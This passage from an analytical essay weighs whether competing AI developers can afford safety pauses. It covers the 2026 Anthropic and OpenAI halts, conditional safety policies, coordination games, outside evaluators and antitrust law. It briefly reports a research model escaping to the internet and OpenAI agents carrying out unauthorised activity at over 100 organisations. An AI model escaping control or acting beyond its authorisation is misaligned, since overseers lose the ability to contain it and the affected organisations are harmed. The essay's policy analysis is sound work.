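The damage to Anthropic was limited. If Fable 5 would have earned a tenth of the company's revenue during the eighteen days it was unavailable, the lost sales would have come to about $230 million, or 2 percent of the quarter's revenue, and less if some customers used Anthropic's older models instead. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points from June to July, and the company's revenue grew by 45 percent in the following quarter. Customers apparently used the older models in the meantime, much as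 Microsoft's server customers had used Windows 2000.

### How the pauses compare with 2002

The table sets these cases beside Microsoft's stand-down.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Length | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February–March 2002 | Worms and a hole in Windows XP | Feature work on Windows | Windows sales | About two months | More than $100 million |
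| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Growing exposure to attack | Most new product features | Sales, release of a new model | Until early summer for most teams | No figure |
| Anthropic, June | Not established | Access to Claude Fable 5 | Sales of older models | About 18 days | No figure |
| OpenAI, July–August | Break-in at Hugging Face | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Sales, smaller training runs | Two weeks | "Great cost and delays" |
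| OpenAI, to 28 August | The break-in and Astra's cyber abilities | Largest planned RL run | Sales, smaller training runs | At most 39 days | Included in the row above |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins during outside tests | Outside cyber evaluations, riskier RL training | Sales, other RL training | Several weeks for RL | No figure |
| OpenAI, 20 September–1 October | A research model's escape to the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Sales, attacks on its own systems | 11 days | No figure |
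| OpenAI, from October | Poor results in internal safety tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of existing models | At least 18 days, if unreleased on 18 November | Slower releases |

Microsoft is the only company that said how much its pause cost. It had little reason to hide the figure, because $100 million made it look serious about security without alarming its shareholders. OpenAI was looking for new investors in the autumn and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so both had a reason not to publish a large figure, and a small one might have suggested that they hadn't given up much for safety.

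Together, OpenAI's halts stopped important parts of its frontier training for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, or a third of the time. Those 25 days are about half the 49-day median gap between a leading developer's releases. Unlike Microsoft, which planned its stand-down, OpenAI could not schedule its halts for a convenient time, and it had to stop again only weeks after resuming.

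### Looking for the losses

In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying OpenAI rose by about one percentage point between July and September and held steady in October, when spending on its models also grew. If pausing drove customers away, OpenAI should have lost some after July.

Investors did not visibly turn away either. In October OpenAI was reportedly still seeking money at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars, and in November Anthropic sold shares above its announced price range. Nobody knows what either company would have been worth without the pauses, so F, the extra cost of financing, could still be above zero. But if the pauses had seriously alarmed investors, the two companies would have struggled to raise money on this scale.

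The customer figures are harder to interpret because OpenAI was also cutting prices. It discounted two cheaper models over the summer, while much of its training was restricted, and the discounts may have hidden a loss of customers who wanted a better model. There is no sign that OpenAI intended this, but a developer that expects its next model to be late could cut prices to hide such a loss.

A small loss would also be hard to detect. By the earlier estimate, a pausing developer might lose about 2 percent of its business in two weeks. OpenAI's customers increased their spending by about that much in October alone. The data are therefore strong evidence against a collapse, but they can't show whether OpenAI lost 2 percent.

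The full effect of a training pause also wouldn't appear straight away. Customers in August were using models that OpenAI had finished months before. The halts would affect them only when a later model arrived late or was less capable than it could have been, and Astra's delay seems to have lasted only weeks. OpenAI's sales in August and September mostly show that customers don't object to a pause in itself.

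Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, could not take full advantage of the halts because it was pausing its own riskier RL training in August. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also made a change similar to OpenAI's ban on live internet access, two weeks before OpenAI announced the ban. Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 in September, which suggests that neither company fell far behind schedule.

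Meta seemed to be a better test, since PYMNTS contrasted it with OpenAI in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. If Meta had won many of OpenAI's business customers by pressing on, some of them should have stopped paying OpenAI, but the total number of businesses paying OpenAI rose. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down, but he also said that Meta had itself delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

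### Affordable, or too short to cost a lead

OpenAI ordered a second halt, which is the best evidence that it could withstand the first. By September its managers knew what the company had lost over the summer, including figures they have not published, but they still stopped a broader range of work while trying to raise money. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written in August that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

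OpenAI also had more to gain from stopping than a company with a secret problem. The break-in at Hugging Face was public, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Businesses that let such agents work on their own systems had reason to worry. As with Zoom, a halt to fix the problem may have kept more customers than it drove away, even though most of the affected organisations may never have been customers.

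However, the companies chose which pauses to make, and presumably chose ones they could bear. Even the hold on OpenAI's largest run lasted at most 39 days, which is shorter than the 41 days that Tunguz estimates a model typically remains the best available. During the hold, researchers moved much of the computing to other models. A developer that stopped all frontier training for six months could not do this, and its rivals would have time to release several models.

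These cases show that developers in close competition can pause, at least briefly. They provide much less evidence about a pause long enough for a developer to lose its lead, because nobody attempted one. Testing that would require a leading developer to stop for longer than its usual gap between releases, without cutting prices, while an equally capable rival carried on.

OpenAI's holding back of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to this. The model was already late when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, at a lower price than the previous version. According to second-hand figures on the German investor page, Anthropic was far ahead of OpenAI in spending the following week, although the two had been almost level in September. If better data confirm that gap, and Anthropic's lower price does not explain it, OpenAI may have lost more from one late release than from both of its halts in training.

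## How competing developers could pause without losing ground

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their customers during the pauses of 2026 partly because they paused at about the same time, apparently without arranging it. A developer that wanted to stop for months would need more reliable protection. It could promise to pause only under certain conditions, agree with its rivals to stop together, or support a law that stops everyone. Or it could get so far ahead that nobody could catch up during a pause, much as Microsoft was on the desktop. All of these mainly reduce K, the loss from departing customers, so the developer would still owe its suppliers for computers it wasn't using.

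### Promises with conditions

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 made the commitment to delay depend on those rivals. Anthropic will now delay development and deployment if it is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It promises no delay if it is level with a careless rival, although in the race model developers cut safety most in that situation.

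The threshold for "highly capable" is high. Under the July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. The promise therefore probably didn't require any of Anthropic's pauses in 2026. In April, after readers found the wording unclear, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It already had that freedom, and rivals and the public can't rely on a freedom to pause as they could on a promise.

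Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Another reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level. A six-month pause could leave up to $23 billion of its computing capacity unused, so the people judging the evidence would have known how much their answer might cost. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some readers to be upset to see Anthropic stop "binding ourselves to the mast", but he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its commitments.

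The new wording creates a similar temptation, because Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead and can avoid a delay by deciding that it doesn't. It admits it will often lack the information to be sure. And if a model remains the best available for only about 41 days, as Tunguz estimated, Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant.

The condition does make it easier for Anthropic to keep its promise, because it never has to stay stopped after a rival catches up. The leader in the race model behaves similarly, slowing down for safety only as far as its lead allows. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could do more to change how others behave, since a developer that improves its safeguards would know that Anthropic won't use weaker ones to get ahead. However, this promise applies only if all competitors at that level have strong measures, so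 a single careless developer is enough to cancel it.

OpenAI also makes some of its precautions depend on its rivals. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* lists the safeguards the company requires before it releases a dangerous model and, for the most dangerous models, during development. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

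Like Anthropic's clause, this one reduces how much ground OpenAI would lose by pausing, because OpenAI can resume sooner if a rival goes ahead without safeguards. But the more careless the rival is, the easier it is for OpenAI to meet the condition about overall risk. Suppose OpenAI's model adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster with full safeguards and one point with weaker ones. If there were no other source of risk, weakening the safeguards would double the total. If a rival's model already created a risk of 10 percent, the total would rise only from 10.5 to 11 percent, which OpenAI might not consider meaningful. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it still allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards most of the way to the rival's level.

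The clause may not last, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after the concerns about Astra. OpenAI paused twice that year even though rivals carried on with most of their work, so it doesn't always treat competition as a reason to continue.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design and build their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it expected to slow down or stop for a time if the other leading developers did the same and it could verify this. Anthropic thought that stopping alone would only change which company led.

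On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among those who signed. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but it did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

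Amodei asked for more in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. He thought little of the pauses people had proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can teach them a great deal, he argued, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

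- **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

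Days earlier, Altman had told his staff that OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other developers but that some might refuse, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. He replied to Amodei that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. The only commitment OpenAI and Anthropic both made was to admit evaluators,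 which doesn't by itself slow development.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown but had delayed one of his own company's models. He seems to think each company can decide for itself when to wait. That is reasonable if the danger comes from a particular model and its developer can recognise it. Deciding alone doesn't help a developer that wants to stop for months but fears what its rivals will do in the meantime. People within Meta also disagreed, since its chief scientist had signed the July statement.

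### What would make a joint pause hold

Axios describes the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In the example below, developers A and B each decide whether to pause or carry on. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A carries on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by carrying on and 3 by pausing. If B carries on, A gets 1 by carrying on and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by carrying on whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both carry on and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

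Developers face this choice again with each new generation of models, so each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose each developer pauses as long as the other does, but never pauses again if the other breaks the agreement. A developer that cheats then gains one extra point now but loses two points in every later round. If d is the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now, a developer does at least as well by keeping the agreement when d is at least one-third, so even a fairly impatient developer would keep it.

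This assumes that each developer discovers at once when the other has cheated. If discovery takes n rounds, the cheater collects 4 points in each of them, and keeping the agreement pays only if

dⁿ ≥ 1/3

If d is 0.8, the agreement holds when developers discover cheating within four rounds (0.8⁴ is 0.41) but fails when they need five (0.8⁵ is 0.328, just under a third). If a round is a month, checks that find a secret training run within four months are enough to deter it.

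Repetition stops helping if a cheater can gain a permanent lead before anyone notices, because the other developer can no longer punish it. That could happen if AI systems start to build their successors quickly, the situation that most worries the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

Anthropic says it expects to pause if it is certain that the others have stopped. This suggests that the developers may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would carry on even then. If Anthropic means this, it must value carrying on alone at less than 3, perhaps because an accident would hurt it too. Suppose that both developers value it at 2. Each then wants to do what the other does, so they can both pause without threatening each other if each has reliable evidence that the other has stopped.

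Pausing alone may also be worth more than zero if the pause is short. OpenAI stopped parts of its training for weeks on its own and kept its customers. If pausing alone were worth 2 to A, A would do better to pause even while B carried on, because carrying on would be worth only 1. A joint agreement therefore matters mainly for pauses long enough that a developer pausing alone would lose its lead.

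#### What evaluators could check

Outside evaluators could help discover cheating sooner. An evaluator with an employee's access can see which training runs are under way and ask researchers what they are doing. But evaluators need to know what counts as pausing. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August, researchers moved most of the computing to other models, and total computing use hardly fell. If an agreement covered only the most advanced models, developers could do the same and make almost as much progress as before. Anthropic recognised in its June essay that the parties would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

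The evaluators' independence is also open to doubt. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a reason not to annoy Anthropic. METR, which Amodei names as a suitable evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. But the magazine objects that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. A rival might be more willing to trust a report that Anthropic has stopped if a government or several developers had chosen the evaluator. Cost is no obstacle for Anthropic, since the Accenture contract's $200 million a year is about 0.3 percent of the computing payments Anthropic owes in the year to September 2027.

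### What antitrust law allows

An agreement to pause could break American law even if every developer kept its word. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the reasons for them. These generally include agreements to limit output, and Felstead, a lawyer who studies antitrust and AI, points out that developers who agree to stop making and releasing new models are, in form, limiting output.

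Developers might lose even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a developer would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. A friendly federal government couldn't fully protect the company, since states and customers can sue too.

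The risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which evaluators test each new model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume when they can meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme.

| Version | How it works | Risk under section 1 |
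|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | More defensible, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | Developers commit to one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |

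Commitments, notifications and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also make it more likely to be illegal because they are evidence of an agreement. When Altman publicly matched Amodei's offer to admit evaluators, each man announced a decision about his own company, which is close to the voluntary version. Two developers could try to pause in the same way, each declaring that it will stay paused only as long as the other does. But careful public wording would not remove the legal risk, because a court can infer an agreement from what companies say and do.

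Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements to pause together. If all the leading developers stop at once, their customers have no better alternative, and for a while the developers have the kind of protection from competition that Microsoft had on the desktop. They could use that protection to make their models safer, or to delay expensive new models and keep prices high.

Felstead proposes several solutions. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, could publish guidance on when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. In Lawfare he also suggested safe harbours, which protect companies that meet set conditions. Felstead (2025) had argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even joint safety tests and shared information could attract antitrust scrutiny. The clearest solution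 would be a statute that requires developers to stop, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors.

The authorities took one official step in the first half of 2026, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission opened a joint public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. The inquiry gives developers no protection until it leads to guidance, and federal guidance doesn't bind the states. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

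### Laws that bind every developer

A law could stop developers that would never join an agreement, which is why Amodei preferred regulation to voluntary cooperation. Regulation would apply to Meta whatever Zuckerberg thought of a slowdown, and no American developer would have to fear losing customers to another that didn't pause.

The US government held back both leading developers in the summer of 2026 without such a law. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials decided it had similar capabilities. Officials had published few rules, so neither company could know in advance what would lead them to intervene. Anthropic also had to keep those models off the market while OpenAI went on selling its own. A law with published thresholds would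 at least apply to both companies in the same way.

By the summer, Congress had a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would set up a more orderly system. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, it would require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors, who would check whether each company follows its own safety rules and whether those rules are adequate. The first draft gave auditors no power to enforce their recommendations, although an aide to one sponsor promised that the final bill would. In return, the bill would stop states from regulating AI development for three years. House Democrats intended to oppose it, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

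Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether the government should be able to block AI models. In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI also supported mandatory tests of the most capable models, but wrote in a policy proposal that month that the testing agency should not be able to "approve or block deployments". Without that power, tests would give developers information about their own models but wouldn't protect a careful company from competitors that release dangerous ones.

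President Donald Trump signed an executive order in June that set up voluntary tests. In September, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators.

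In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave an early outline of the kind of law Amodei wanted, which the United States still lacked. He suggested rules on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and the pace of frontier development, along with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In June his company, Anthropic, had said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants the option but sees no present need to use it, but they don't make clear what would persuade the company to support a complete halt.

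#### Developers abroad

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. According to Transformer, the research group Neo Research found DeepSeek v4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, three to six months behind the Western frontier in general capabilities and cyber risk. That gap limits how much time an American slowdown could gain. With a four-month lead, American developers could stop for four months before a rival moving at its usual speed caught up. If they worked at half speed instead, the rival would need eight months to catch up, but they would make four months of progress in that time, so either way they would gain four months for safety work.

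A two-month pause like Microsoft's would fit within this lead, but Amodei's extra year or two would not. He therefore needs either a wider lead, which he hopes export controls on chips will help preserve, or an agreement with China. This estimate of the lead could be too low. American developers have unreleased models that are better than the ones they sell, and Chinese developers may slow when they have fewer American advances to learn from.

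An agreement with China looked unlikely in the autumn of 2026. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep China out of AI governance. The two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help them respond to an accident but would give neither side a way to check whether the other had stopped training.

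#### Models that anyone can download

Openly released models are a further difficulty. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and run it, and no authority can take it back. A law could stop American companies from releasing new models this way, but customers could still download Chinese models or use those they already had. During a long pause, some price-conscious customers would probably switch to these models, and the pausing developers would lose their business even though no American rival was gaining ground.

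Critics suspect that the proposals are really meant to limit open models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting established companies. The American Conservative argues that heavy requirements would destroy new companies and that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

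The objection has some force. A start-up that spends $1 billion a year would need a fifth of its budget to pay for an evaluation contract as large as the one Anthropic reportedly signed. Lawmakers could exempt companies below a certain level of capability, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. However, a newcomer would then face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. Public funding for evaluators would reduce this problem, but a pause would still preserve the leaders' advantage for as long as it lasted. A rule can be both profitable for Anthropic and necessary for safety, so none of this shows that the dangers are invented.

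### One developer far ahead

Agreements and laws are meant to let several developers stop as freely as a single dominant one could. If one developer were two years ahead, it could stop for a year, study its models and still be a year ahead when it resumed. It would not have to persuade Zuckerberg, Congress or China. Section 1 of the Sherman Act would not prevent the pause, because a company that pauses alone has made no agreement. In the race model such a leader chooses full safety, and Microsoft's five years without a new version of Windows show that a dominant supplier can keep its customers through a long delay.

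Amodei adds that a leading company can raise standards elsewhere. He describes asking people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

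The first argument against concentration is that a company has less motive to make its products safe when it can't lose its customers, as with Internet Explorer after Microsoft beat Netscape. A dominant AI developer would still fear accidents that could destroy it, but it would have too little reason to prevent disasters that mostly harm other people. Strict liability could restore some of that motive, if courts and governments were strong enough to enforce it against such a company.

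A developer two years ahead might be too powerful for that. Anthropic's policy warns that AI able to automate research in fields such as weapons and energy could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. It recommends that developers at that stage restrict what even their chief executives can do with the models. If the leading model also helped its owner build better ones, the lead might keep growing, and nobody outside the company could correct its mistakes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes the dangers of AI worse but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that the chief executive calling for the slowdown runs Anthropic, which is currently winning the race.

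The danger of such power seems the stronger objection, because good safety rules can't replace a motive if nobody can enforce them. The argument for concentration also depends on a lead that no developer has. Amodei's extra year or two is about nine to eighteen times the 41 days that a model typically remains the best. A developer could gain such a lead only by moving much faster than its rivals for a long time, which means taking the risks that the lead is supposed to make unnecessary. Several developers might try this at once, each believing that it would be the careful one after it had won.

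Alberto thinks two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. Two developers are easier to monitor than five, and customers who distrust one can still go to the other. But the two could collude more easily, and a pause by both would last only as long as their lead over everyone else.
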